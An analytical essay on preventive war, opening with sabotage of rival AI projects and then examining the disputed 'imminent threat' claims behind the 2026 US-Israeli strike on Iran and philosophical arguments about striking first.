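They also argue that the process would probably take months or years, which would leave time to respond. If so, a government would also have time to investigate, and the case for striking on suspicion would be weak. Waiting would be very risky only if the final stage took days, and the government would then have hardly any evidence to act on.

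A regime of sabotage also requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that their security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Developers who expect sabotage have a strong reason to improve their defences, as Iraq did when it hid its laboratories after 1981. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Better security would also hide the evidence a government needs to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

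Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that governments would go that far. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. These are reasons to expect few false alarms for now, but also that a government convinced of the threat will be frightened and short of time.

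*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines what the leading state could do to make a preventive war less likely. It suggests that the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use an AI advantage to trample them, and that even a modest increase in their confidence might keep them from attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja think such promises would achieve little, since an American assurance of peaceful intentions would not reassure Russia. Inspectors could make an assurance more believable by checking what a data centre was doing, but the leading state would have to accept that the inspectors would also learn how to disable the data centre.

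## Who decides that a threat is great enough: Iran in 2026

Somebody has to estimate the chance of an attack and set the threshold above which a government will strike first. The chance is a matter of fact, although an uncertain one. The threshold depends partly on facts, such as how well a strike would work, and partly on values, such as how many foreign civilians the government will put at risk to protect its own soldiers. American intelligence agencies are supposed to estimate the facts, and elected leaders to decide whether those facts justify force. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American officials argued in public over who was entitled to say that the Iranian threat had been imminent.

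### Estimating a danger and deciding to act on it

Analysts have read the intercepted messages and studied the photographs, but voters do not choose them and cannot remove them, whereas a president who starts a bad war can lose the next election. Analysts who had recommended a war would also have a reason to interpret later evidence in its favour. Mark Chandler, who teaches intelligence studies at Coastal Carolina University, says the agencies never dictate policy and should not even suggest it (quoted in Jacobson, 2026, *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats. Is that true?*).

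Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 5 percent. A president who expects a short war with few losses might set his threshold for striking at 3 percent and strike, while one who expects a long war might set it at 12 percent and wait. Neither has misread the intelligence, and voters can judge their priorities. But if the president who strikes says only that an attack was "imminent", voters can't tell whether he has a low threshold, knows something the analysts don't, or rejected their estimate because it didn't suit him.

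The word "imminent" means that an attack is close, which analysts can estimate, but it also implies that the danger is great enough to justify force, which analysts should not decide. A president who claims sole authority to decide whether a threat is imminent can therefore overrule the analysts' forecast without admitting it.

Analysts can also misuse the word "imminent". An agency that refused to call a threat imminent until an attack was more likely than not would in effect impose a 50 percent threshold on a president who might reasonably act at 8 percent. It would do better to report the probability and likely timing of an attack and let the president decide whether to call the threat imminent. But it must report both. Stephen Marrin, who directs the intelligence analysis programme at James Madison University, told Jacobson that the debate over Iran was about "how much of a threat, how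 imminent, and with what consequences", and that the agencies were responsible for answering all three.

### From the 2025 assessment to the 2026 war

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She said that its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. In June, President Donald Trump said, "She's wrong", according to Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026). That month Israel and Iran fought a twelve-day war, which ended after American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Trump said the bombing had "obliterated" the nuclear programme.

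In 2025 Trump and Gabbard disagreed about a fact, not about how much danger the United States should tolerate. Iran had enriched about 440 kilograms of uranium to 60 percent, far above the level a power station needs and close to weapons grade, so it was much closer to being able to build a bomb than the words "not building" might suggest. But Gabbard's statement was about whether Khamenei had decided to build one, and the uranium stockpile could not settle that.

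Negotiations followed the bombing. Days before the second attack, Trump said in his State of the Union address that Iran had been warned not to rebuild its weapons programme and was "starting it all over". On 28 February the United States and Israel killed Khamenei, and by the next day they had hit more than 1,000 targets.

### The reasons officials gave

Senior officials explained the decision to reporters on a call on the day of the attack, but took no questions. They described a danger from Iran's conventional missiles and a longer-term danger from its nuclear programme. RFE/RL reported one official's claim that Iran might use its missiles "preemptively" or in response to action against it. He argued that destroying the missiles first would lead to fewer American deaths than waiting.

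This claim covers two different situations. Iran may have been planning to strike first, in which case the American attack may have forestalled it, or it may have been prepared to strike only in response, in which case attacking it was the surest way to provoke missile strikes on American bases. The day after the call, Pentagon officials told congressional staff that no intelligence suggested Iran had planned to attack American forces first, according to a Reuters report in the Bangor Daily News (2026). They still described Iran's missiles and allied militias as an imminent threat.

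Reuters cited two people familiar with the briefing. The Associated Press cited three in *US intel did not suggest a preemptive strike from Iran* (Arab News), and ABC News cited four in *Trump admin told congressional staff that intel suggested Iran wasn't preparing* (The Pulse of NH, 2026). These reports make it very likely that officials said this. But all three describe what the administration told Congress that Sunday, so they are not separate findings about Iran.

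The White House did not withdraw the claim. On 17 March its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, wrote that Trump had "strong and compelling evidence that Iran was going to attack the United States first". She said it came from many sources but did not publish any of it.

House Speaker Mike Johnson had suggested another reason to expect an attack on American forces. In his account, the White House believed Israel would strike Iran with or without American help. Suppose there was an 80 percent chance that Israel would attack alone, and that the chance of Iran hitting American bases was 60 percent if Israel attacked and 2 percent if it held back. The overall chance of an attack on the bases would be about 48 percent. A president could accurately say that American troops were in grave danger, even though Iran was very unlikely to start the fighting. But he could also have cut the risk to 2 percent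 by persuading Israel to wait. Trump and CIA Director John Ratcliffe both denied that Israel had forced Trump to act.

On the nuclear programme, the officials said Iran could make advanced centrifuges and had kept its enriched uranium. They also said it had turned down an American offer of free nuclear fuel and insisted on enriching its own uranium. That is reasonable evidence that Iran wanted to keep the option of a bomb, though a government might also refuse such an offer to avoid depending on an enemy for fuel. The officials conceded that a short-term agreement might have been possible. Oman, which was mediating, thought the talks were still promising.

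Trump also said Iran would soon have a missile that could reach the United States, but Reuters' sources said intelligence reports did not support this. Gabbard told the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March that Iran had technology it could use to begin developing a militarily viable intercontinental missile before 2035, if it chose to. When the committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, asked whether Iran might have one in as few as six months, Ratcliffe agreed that it would gain the ability "if left unimpeded" but gave no date.

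The evidence was better for Iran's build-up of shorter-range missiles, which few members of Congress dispute, according to Roll Call. Johnson said Iran was building them faster than anyone in the region could match. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, pointed out that the June war had destroyed many of Iran's air defences and that Iran was rebuilding them, so American pilots would face more danger later. These are serious reasons to consider a preventive strike, because they show that a later war would be harder, but they are not evidence that Iran was about to start one.

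### Kent, Gabbard and Ratcliffe

Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned on 17 March. He wrote that "Iran posed no imminent threat to our nation" and blamed the war on pressure from Israel and "its powerful American lobby". Kim (2026), in *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat*, describes him as a former special forces soldier with 11 combat deployments and reports that Democrats had opposed his appointment because of his links to far-right figures. Trump replied that he had always thought Kent was "weak on security" and that Iran had been "a tremendous threat".

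Kent's statement is worth taking seriously because of the post he held, which he gave up to make it. But he published no evidence, his centre dealt mainly with terrorism, and he had criticised American military ambitions abroad before. His claim about Israel is separate from his claim about whether the threat was imminent. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, said he strongly disagreed with many of Kent's views but agreed that there was no credible evidence of an imminent threat.

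Gabbard testified the next day. In a written statement submitted beforehand, she said the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had since made "no efforts" to restore it. She added that earth and cement blocked the entrances to the underground sites the Americans had bombed. She left this out when she spoke, and said instead that before the war Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure" and was refusing inspectors access to key facilities (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*).

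Both versions could be true, since a country can clear rubble and repair buildings without restoring its centrifuges. But a listener who heard only the spoken version would think Iran was closer to a bomb. When Warner asked about the change, Gabbard said that "time was running long", according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn't address foreign threats to US elections* (2026). Warner accused her of omitting "the parts that contradict the president". Lack of time explains cutting a sentence better than it explains replacing it with another short one. Nobody has shown why she made the change. The written version was publicly available, unlike the dissents on Iraq that the Bush administration kept secret in 2002.

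Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator, asked her whether "no efforts" was the agencies' assessment, and she said yes. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that she also said Iran "maintained intention" to rebuild its enrichment programme, without saying whether the agencies considered that a threat. Ossoff then asked whether they had assessed that there was an imminent nuclear threat. She answered that the president was "the only person who can determine what is and is not an imminent threat".

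Gabbard was right that the president decides whether a danger justifies force. But Ossoff had asked what the agencies believed, and she could have told him how soon they thought Iran might have a weapon without saying whether that justified a war. She again declined to answer the next day in the House, when Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat, asked whether Iran had been weeks away from a weapon. According to ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump* (2026), he then asked why the agencies had jobs if the president could ignore them. They would still have a purpose, because an accurate estimate can help a president make a better decision. But Congress and the public cannot judge that decision if the agencies will not tell them the estimate.

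Gabbard may have had little freedom to answer. She had once warned that a war with Iran would make Iraq and Afghanistan "look like a picnic", and in 2025 Trump had publicly dismissed her assessment. In Rev's transcript, *Senate Intelligence Hearing on 3/18/26* (2026), Warner says Trump had also fired the head of a defence intelligence agency for an assessment that contradicted his claim to have obliterated Iran's programme. If Warner is right about the reason, other officials would have noticed. Gabbard risked her job by writing the "no efforts" sentence, so it deserves particular weight.

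Ratcliffe was much more willing to describe the danger. Asked whether anything indicated that Iran had given up its nuclear ambitions or its desire for missiles that could threaten American troops, he said the intelligence "reflects the contrary". He said he disagreed with Kent. He called Iran "a constant threat to the United States for an extended period of time" and said it had also "posed an immediate threat at this time", according to CNN's uncorrected transcript, *U.S. Senate Intel Committee Hearing on "Worldwide Threats"* (2026).

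His evidence included Iran's missile build-up during the negotiations and its "specific plans" to hit American interests and energy sites in the region. He also told Rounds that Iran had not been negotiating in good faith, and offered to give the details in a closed session. This is more than Kent offered, and senators may have heard a fuller case in private. But as Roll Call observed, having such plans is not the same as being about to carry them out. Armed forces routinely plan for wars they do not intend to start. A government that feared an American attack would have had a list of American targets whether or not it meant to strike first, so the plans alone are weak evidence that Iran meant to do so.

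On the nuclear programme, Ratcliffe's testimony was closer to Gabbard's written statement than to Trump's claim. He said that Iran had exactly as much uranium enriched to 60 percent as before the 2025 strikes, because it had been unwilling or unable to make more. He meant this as praise for the strikes, but it also makes it harder to argue that Iran's nuclear programme had become an urgent danger by February.

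### Whether capability and hostility are enough

Gordon Sondland, a former ambassador who served under Trump, gave the fullest defence of the president's authority in an opinion article for Fox News. He accepts that troops massing on a border are easy to recognise as an imminent threat, but says that a nuclear programme advances in small steps and its leaders can make sure that no single step looks decisive. If the United States waits until Iran is ready to launch, he argues, it will have few options left. He would call a threat imminent when a country has long intended to do harm and is becoming more capable of it. He thinks Iran has shown this intent since 1979 through its slogans and its support for militias. In his view, an Iran one or two years from a deliverable warhead would already be an imminent threat.

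Sondland is right that a strict rule about timing can make a government wait until a strike would bring much heavier losses. He also admits it is "a legitimate fear" that governments could use a broader definition to justify unnecessary wars. But a government can be hostile without intending to launch a nuclear attack that would bring devastating retaliation. Iran gave weapons to groups that killed Americans, and it fired missiles at American bases in 2020 and 2025, but both times it fired in response to an American attack.

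An intent that has lasted 47 years also cannot explain why the United States had to act in February 2026. The case for that date depends on Iran's capability, but Sondland's figure of one or two years is conditional, and Gabbard's written statement implies that Iran was making no progress towards restoring enrichment. Even if Sondland was right about the timing, a year would usually be long enough to try inspections or further talks first, unless the target was about to become much harder to hit.

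Sondland concludes that the decision rests on the president's judgement and instincts, including what he senses from "the hairs on the back of his neck" and cannot learn from data. Presidents have to decide on incomplete evidence, but instinct is a poor reason to overrule an estimate of probability, given how overconfident the officials in Jeffrey Friedman's surveys were. Relying on instinct is easier to justify when a president is choosing how much risk the country should accept, because no analyst can calculate that for him.

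The president also needs estimates of what a strike will cause. In 2025 the agencies had told Congress that Iran could attack targets across the region and disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. Iran did both after February. Two days before the hearing, Trump said nobody, not even "the greatest experts", had expected it to hit the Gulf states. Gabbard told senators the agencies had long expected Iran to use the strait as leverage, but she would not say whether she had told Trump so before the war. Ratcliffe said he briefed Trump 10 to 15 times a week.

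A president may reasonably decide to accept the closure of the strait, but he has no special authority on whether Iran will close it. O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, argues that Trump's decisions were at fault at each stage, not the agencies' analysis. The testimony supports O'Neill on the strait and on enrichment. It is harder to judge whether he is right about the feared first strike, because the agencies have not published what they told Trump about it.

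The war also made Iranian intentions harder to estimate. Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father, and Gabbard told the House that the agencies considered him more hardline. She agreed that the United States was less sure of the Iranian leaders' intentions than it had been 60 days earlier. She had also told the Senate that if a hostile regime survived, it would probably spend years rebuilding its missiles and drones. The agencies may therefore be less certain when the next president asks them whether Iran is about to attack.

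### Later warnings that Iran would strike first

Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum of understanding on 18 June, but talks made little progress and clashes resumed in July, according to Yeni Şafak's *Israel, US agree on joint plans for possible Iran escalation, media report*. On 23 July, Eyal (2026) reported in *Western intelligence* that Western agencies thought Iran might try to draw Israel back into the war and could even strike first. Iran wanted to avenge Khamenei, and it might hope to exploit disagreements between Israel and the United States. It might also expect the November elections to make Trump reluctant to respond.

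On the same day, Trump said he was close to deciding on a "massive attack, bigger than ever before" against Iran. Anyone estimating the chance of an Iranian first strike therefore had to allow for the effect of American threats. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said in September that mounting American pressure could push Tehran into striking Israel (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Israel readies Iran strike plans as US pressure raises risk of attack*).

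By 2 December, more than four months after the first warning, Israeli officials still said they feared an Iranian first strike on Israel, and the reports record no such strike. Iran had by then attacked targets in Bahrain and Kuwait, but it was already exchanging fire with American forces and was under an American naval blockade. Those attacks are therefore weak evidence of whether it would have started hostilities in February.

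That does not prove the July assessment wrong. The agencies reportedly said that Iran "may" attack, without giving a probability or a deadline, so almost any outcome would be consistent with the assessment. If they meant a 20 percent chance of an attack by December, they also meant an 80 percent chance of none. Katz had also promised a "crushing blow" in reply to any attack, and that threat may have deterred Iran.

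Meanwhile the Israeli government was making its own case for striking again. *IDF declares Israel prepared to attack Iran without US* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported on 26 November that officials were warning of a surprise Iranian attack and that Katz had accused Iran of developing chemical weapons. *Israel on high alert over Iran* (Weiss, 2026) described a different argument, that Iran was rebuilding so fast that it would soon undo the gains of the earlier wars. Trump questioned how immediate the chemical threat was. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's opponents accused him of wanting a war to stay in office while on trial for corruption. They had an interest in making that accusation because they were trying to form a government to replace him.

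*Israel was 'a step away' from attacking Iran*, by Stephen N R, cites an Associated Press report in which a regional security official used the phrase "a step away" to describe Israel's plans. Netanyahu's office called the report "fake news". The article also cites a New York Times report that two senior Israeli security officials feared Israel's preparations might lead Iran to strike first.

Suppose Israel puts the chance of an Iranian first strike at 5 percent and would attack if that chance rose above 12.5 percent. If Israel mobilises as a precaution and frightens Iran enough to raise the chance to 15 percent, it will have created the danger that justifies its attack. The new estimate would be correct, so better analysis of Iranian intentions would not prevent the war. Analysts would have to tell ministers how much of the danger came from the mobilisation, and ministers would have to consider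 scaling it back.

Some Iranian commentators were arguing that Iran should strike first. *Sitrep*, a Conflicts Forum newsletter that compiles Iranian and regional commentary, includes a case for pre-emptive war and an article calling for Iran to move from deterrence to initiative. By Sondland's test their argument would be strong, since Israel had the means to attack, was openly threatening to do so, and had attacked twice in eighteen months. Sondland would presumably reply that Iran is the aggressor and Israel is defending itself. But Iran's leaders say the opposite, and his test gives neither government a reason to doubt its own judgement.

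### Whether the February warning was true

Iran fired missiles at American bases and Gulf states after 28 February, but this does not show that it had been about to attack, because it would probably have done the same if it had planned only to retaliate. Evidence from before the war is more useful. The public evidence for a planned first strike consists of officials' assertions and Ratcliffe's reference to plans. The Pentagon's briefing to congressional staff counts against it, as do statements by senators of both parties that they had heard no evidence of an imminent strike.

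Finding no sign of a planned attack is stronger evidence that none was planned if the search was good, and American and Israeli intelligence knew enough about Iran to help kill its supreme leader. Cotton boasted at the hearing that there was "no one or no thing close to you that might not betray you". If a planned first strike had seemed 10 percent likely beforehand, and the agencies would have detected 80 percent of real plans, finding nothing should have lowered the chance to about 2 percent. This calculation does not hold if Trump had the evidence Leavitt described.

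In Iraq, searchers could eventually establish that the weapons did not exist. Inspectors could also check whether Iran was restarting enrichment, if Iran let them in. But they could not check whether Khamenei, who is now dead, had meant to attack American forces in March. An order to launch, a dated record of his decision or testimony from his commanders might answer that question, but none has become public, and neither has the American intelligence that Trump saw before he decided.

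## Fixed rules and outside review instead of case-by-case judgement

In February 2026 the governments that feared an Iranian attack judged the evidence for it themselves, and outsiders still cannot tell whether they judged correctly. Some philosophers and lawyers want to leave governments less room for such judgements. They propose either a fixed rule, usually that no state may strike until an attack is imminent, or a duty to show the evidence to someone else before striking.

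The argument for a fixed rule runs roughly like this:

1. Governments that judge their own danger are often wrong.
2. They raise false alarms more often than they miss threats.
3. Any state can invoke a rule that permits early strikes, so we should judge the rule by all its uses, including those by mistaken or dishonest governments.
4. States should therefore wait until an attack is imminent.

Supporters of the rule can admit that a particular early strike would do more good than harm. They argue that states would still do better overall by following the rule even in such cases, because states cannot reliably pick out the exceptions. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning rule consequentialism.

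### What a general permission would do

Suppose 100 governments each suspect that a rival will attack in a few years, and five of them are right. If they may act on their own judgement, they strike four of the five real attackers and 20 of the 95 harmless states. Under an imminence rule, they must wait until an attack is about to begin, and two of those four attackers mobilise visibly enough for a pre-emptive strike to work just as well. Allowing early strikes therefore prevents two more attacks but leads to 20 needless strikes on harmless states.

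With the costs used earlier, forestalling an attack saves the striker 780 and a needless strike costs it 70. The permission saves 1,560 and costs 1,400, so the governments that use it gain slightly overall. But if each needless strike also costs the people of the harmless state 100, they lose 2,000, which brings the total cost to 3,400, more than twice what the permission saves. If the governments had struck only five harmless states, the total cost would have been 850 and the permission would have been worth having. The case for the rule therefore depends mainly on how badly governments judge distant threats.

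David Luban, who teaches law and philosophy at Georgetown University, thinks governments judge threats badly even when they are honest. In *Preventive War* (2004), he builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who feared that a right of preventive war would make war a routine part of politics. An imminent attack shows that an enemy has moved from diplomacy to force, but an arms programme, a new alliance or a redeployment of troops does not, because governments do these things all the time. Luban also mentions Henry Kissinger's warning that prevention should not become a universal principle. Such a principle would give India and Pakistan a right to attack each other.

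The cases that a preventive doctrine adds are the hardest to judge. Reasonable people disagree about distant dangers and rarely weigh them rationally when they are frightened, and the other state's leaders may not know what they will do in five years. Governments can also exaggerate a threat in bad faith, as Luban thinks American leaders did over Iraq. He gives this less weight because his other objections apply to honest governments too.

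He adds that the doctrine makes rivals dangerous to each other. If two states each see a 3 percent chance that the other wants to attack for its own reasons, both wait, because that is below the 8.2 percent strike threshold from the earlier example. But if each also sees a 6 percent chance that the other will strike out of fear, the combined chance is almost 9 percent, and both have a reason to strike first.

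### How well the premises hold

The Iraq case and the surveys of overconfident officials support the claim that governments misjudge threats. The surveys also found that officials lean towards false positives. Lee (2007) adds in *Preventive Intervention* that states tend to seek absolute security, which no war can give them. He quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who observed that past arguments for preventive war "have proved terribly wrong".

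The surprise attacks of 1941, 1973 and 2023 are weak counter-examples to an imminence rule, because the rule would have let the governments under threat prepare, or even strike once they saw the attack coming. Stronger counter-examples are cases in which only an early strike would have helped. Germany in 1936 may be one, though historians would agree on few others.

It is hard to word a rule permitting preventive war so that only some countries would use it. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan points out that critics could accuse the United States of much of what the Bush administration held against Iraq, including its weapons, recent wars and threats. An American official could answer that only unjust threats justify a strike. McMahan agrees, but the citizens of most countries believe that the threats they face are unjust and the ones they pose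 are not, so they would all apply the amended rule in their own favour.

In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (2006), the philosopher Randall Dipert rejects the inference that letting every state wage preventive war must cause more wars. He appeals to simulations of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. He is right that more wars would not necessarily follow, since some aggressors might behave better if they expected others to strike early. But Tit-for-Tat, the successful strategy he cites, copies the other player's previous move, so it punishes an act that has already happened. This is closer to retaliation than to prevention. Tit-for-Tat also copes poorly with mistakes. If one of two Tit-for-Tat players misreads a friendly move as hostile, they can go on punishing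 each other for a long time.

A more practical objection is that the rule makes no difference. The Carnegie Council essay *Striking First* (2003) reports no known case in which international law stopped a government that had decided on war. Luban replies that a moral rule should be judged by whether it would do good if most states followed it most of the time. This answers the philosophical question but not the practical one, because a government that expects its rivals to ignore the rule gains little safety from following it. The rule can still matter without ever blocking a decision if it makes allies, voters and officials harder to persuade.

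### The exception for rogue states

Luban does not think the rule should be absolute. He sees some merit in the argument for an early war against Germany in the 1930s, but only because of the peculiarities of Hitler's regime. Hitler had publicly advocated aggression and glorified violence from the start of his career, and he openly acted on these views.

Luban would therefore permit preventive war against a rogue state that poses a serious threat, but only by the threatened country itself, not by a third party on its behalf. The threat must be one of physical danger to the country's people and homeland, so a threat to its prosperity does not count. He would extend the exception to rogue states with links to terrorists, but only if the terrorists could do large-scale harm. He doubts that the exception covers the Iraq war, because the right to wage it would belong to whichever country Iraq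 actually threatened.

The rule depends heavily on that limit. On public evidence alone, Saddam Hussein looked very much like a ruler to whom the exception should apply, since he had invaded two neighbours and used chemical weapons. He lacked the means to attack the United States and, as far as anyone can tell, the wish to do so. But the Bush administration said that he did threaten the United States, and a government applying Luban's rule to its own case would have had to decide for itself whether that was true.

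In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, Henry Shue (2005), a philosopher at Oxford, replied that Luban had underrated his own point about rivals who fear each other. Shue compares two worlds. Where states rarely strike first, each can safely wait, which makes it safer for the others to wait as well. Where first strikes are permissible, each has more reason to fear the others and therefore more reason to attack. Shue accepts that states in the first world still break the rule against striking first, sometimes with terrible results, but one common motive for starting a war has largely gone.

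Shue allows his own exception for what he calls predatory enemies, who will attack whenever they can, whatever anyone else does. Threatening them cannot make them more hostile, though he adds that it might make them more desperate, so that they use their worst weapons while they still can. This category is narrower than Luban's, because a government may be cruel, aggressive towards its neighbours and hostile to the United States without being set on attacking it. Asked how many of the governments that Bush called rogue states were already unconditionally committed to attacking the United States, Shue answered, "None now". He counted the Taliban, who had helped in the attacks of September 2001, as a past example.

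Threatening the wrong governments does harm even if nobody carries out the threat. Suppose a state announces that it may strike any of ten rogue governments, and only one is predatory. If the announcement raises the chance that each of the other nine will attack from 1 to 3 percent, it adds an expected 0.18 attacks. To break even, the policy would have to cut the chance that the predatory government will attack by 18 percentage points. Shue therefore wants any list of targets to be short, precise and stable. He notes that vagueness can help deterrence, since an enemy unsure where the line lies may stay well back from it. But a vague threat of preventive attack frightens people who had no plan to attack.

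American officials used the category loosely. In September 2003 John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, said that whether Iraq had possessed forbidden weapons "isn't really the issue", and mentioned the scientists Saddam Hussein had kept. Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ scientists who could build nuclear weapons.

Shue describes Luban as largely defending Bush's policy. This is a little unfair, because Luban rejected the general doctrine and doubted that his exception to it covered Iraq. Their positions are closer than Shue's description suggests. Luban would look at a regime's character and record, while Shue would look at whether its hostility depends on what others do. Shue's test fits the logic of mutual fear better but is harder to apply, because it requires judging what a government would do if it felt safe.

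### Near threats and certain threats

McMahan gives the usual explanation of why timing matters, that it is evidence of whether an attack will come. An attack in progress is compelling evidence that someone means harm, an imminent attack is weaker but still good evidence, and a distant threat is mostly speculation. On this view, imminence is a rule of evidence that stands in for a probability nobody can measure directly.

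Ezekiel Vergara, a doctoral student in philosophy, argues that states should ask how certain an attack is instead of using imminence as a stand-in for certainty. In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, he imagines one state with a 5 percent chance of being attacked in three days and another with a 95 percent chance of being attacked in ten years. Each can repel the attack only by striking immediately. He thinks an imminence rule permits the first state to strike and forbids the second from doing so, which seems the wrong way round.

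His first case is realistic. An officer who sees a single missile warning may face an attack that would be minutes away but has less than a 10 percent chance of being real. But the traditional rule may not permit a strike in that case, because an attack with only a 5 percent chance of happening is probably not imminent, however soon it would come.

The second case is hard to find in practice. Suppose the other state's leaders are now fully committed to attacking in ten years, and there is a 5 percent chance each year that a coup, a treaty or a change of mind will end the plan. The chance that the plan survives is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, the yearly chance of abandoning the plan would have to be about half of one percent, and no intelligence agency could measure that. Vergara concedes that such certainty may be impossible in practice and that imminence is often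 a reasonable proxy for it. He thinks this is irrelevant to what the moral distinction is, but it matters a great deal to anyone choosing a rule for governments, because governments can only act on what they can find out.

His own standard is also stricter than it first appears. He concludes that a state that sees a 10 percent chance of invasion is not permitted to strike, although 10 percent is above the strike threshold in several of the earlier examples. He does not specify how certain a state must be before it may strike.

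McMahan's Paralysis Case is a better challenge. An illness will paralyse you completely for a time, starting in about a week. An old enemy tells you he will kill you while you are helpless. You overhear him planning it and find his diary, in which he sets out the details and writes that the prospect of punishment will not deter him. The police believe him when he says you are deluded, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks it is permissible to kill him now, because you will be unable to move by the time the attack is imminent.

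In such a case the last chance to act comes long before the attack, so anyone who follows a rule to wait will be killed. Governments say they are in this position when a weapons programme is about to move under a mountain. But in McMahan's example, the killing seemed justified only after he had added a confession, a conspiracy and a diary, removed the police, and ruled out bodyguards and other hospitals. A government with equally good evidence about a foreign leader would have a strong case for an exception. Neither the case for attacking Iraq in 2003 nor the public case for attacking Iran in 2026 rested on evidence nearly that good.

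Some lawyers would extend the word "imminent" to cover cases where a state is about to lose its chance to act. A list of factors associated with Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government legal adviser, and published in the journal JUSTICE (2026) includes the probability and scale of the attack and whether the state will have another chance to act effectively with less harm. Under the same list, a state need not know where an attack will take place. Bakircioglu, in *The Right to Self-Defence in National and International Law*, argues against treating imminence as only a proxy for necessity. In his account, the requirement also marks the point at which institutions can no longer protect someone and private force becomes legitimate. This reasoning supports the rule well inside a state with police, but between states its strength depends on how much protection the Security Council can offer.

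Nabulsi goes further and would replace imminence with sufficient risk, which combines the probability of an attack with its magnitude. This handles both of Vergara's cases and explains why a small raid certain to come tomorrow may not justify a war. Michael Doyle's standards for preventive war have a similar structure. As Banta (2018) summarises them in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, Doyle weighs the lethality and likelihood of the threat and the legitimacy and legality of the response, and strength on one standard can make up for weakness on another.

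Under a sufficient risk standard, a government would again be multiplying its own estimates of probability and harm. If it puts the probability at twice its true value and the likely harm at three times, it overstates the risk sixfold. Under an imminence rule, these errors would not lead to war without some sign that the attack was about to begin, such as an army moving up, which other governments might be able to see. Letting the size of the harm make up for a low probability also brings back the argument behind the one percent doctrine. Supporters of the standard could require a minimum probability, however great the harm, and have outsiders check that it is met. Without a safeguard like this, the standard would allow most of the mistakes that the rule was meant to prevent.

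In *Retaliatory sovereignty*, a paper about Israel and Iran, Iruobe and Uhumuavbi (2026) find that claims of self-defence increasingly rely on predictions of risk, and that such claims stretch the limits of time and evidence in Article 51.

### What a government must know before it strikes

The older writers on war cared about evidence at least as much as timing. Vattel's warning against "vague and doubtful suspicions" requires whoever strikes first to have solid grounds, but does not specify how close the enemy's attack must be. Dipert reports that Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, allowed preventive war in rare cases where an enemy's future attack was a "moral certainty" and not merely feared. Dipert also counts Vattel among the supporters of preventive war, which is consistent with Vattel's warning if he supported such a war only when the suspicion was no longer doubtful.

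Dipert turns this into a standard with two parts. The first is that the threat to the nation's existence must actually be substantial, an attack must be coming, the attack must be unjustified, and waiting must seriously increase the danger. The second is that the government must have strong, objective grounds for believing each of these things. If it has those grounds but one of its beliefs later proves false, its decision to strike was right but the strike itself was unjustified. The second part separates an honest false alarm from a reckless one. Judging the invasion of Iraq by this standard would mean asking what grounds officials had in March 2003, when inspectors had reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

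Dipert thinks urgency matters only because it affects what a state can know. If a state could know that a devastating attack was certain but not when it would come, he sees no reason why it should have to suffer the first strike. He compares this to having a neighbour who has attacked your family before, has sworn to do so again and has just received a mortar. He also expects technology to allow more preventive wars to meet whatever standard of evidence we choose.

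Four conditions are hard to meet, though, when each needs its own evidence. If a government is 90 percent sure of each, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 66 percent. Better intelligence can also weaken the case for striking early, because a government that can watch an enemy closely enough to justify an early strike may also be able to see when the enemy commits itself, and wait until then at little extra risk. The earlier inspection example suggests how valuable waiting can be.

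### People who have not yet done wrong

Even perfect evidence would leave a moral objection to preventive war. McMahan asks what the people under attack have done to make themselves liable to attack, and he compares preventive war with punishment. Even if prison's only purpose were to protect the public from future crimes, we could still insist on imprisoning only people who had committed a crime, because anyone else has done nothing to forfeit the right to be free. The law does punish conspiracy, but a conspirator has already acted on the plan.

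This objection is weakest when the targets are leaders, because a ruler who has ordered his generals to prepare an unprovoked invasion has already done something wrong, much as a conspirator has. It is much stronger when the targets are soldiers, who will make up most of the dead. Lee argues that soldiers do not necessarily intend aggression just because their rulers do. They may be training, guarding a depot or asleep. If nobody in the enemy's forces is a legitimate target, he says, the war cannot be fought justly, so it cannot be just to start it.

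Lee thinks pre-emption escapes the objection because the attack has begun, although it has not yet landed. A defender of prevention might doubt that the line is so clean, since many of the Egyptian conscripts whom Israel struck in 1967 may also have known nothing of their government's intentions. If ignorance protects a soldier a year before an attack, it should give him some protection the day before. The main difference is the chance that killing him is unnecessary. McMahan himself thinks preventive war can be just in principle, but under constraints so strict that it very rarely is in practice.

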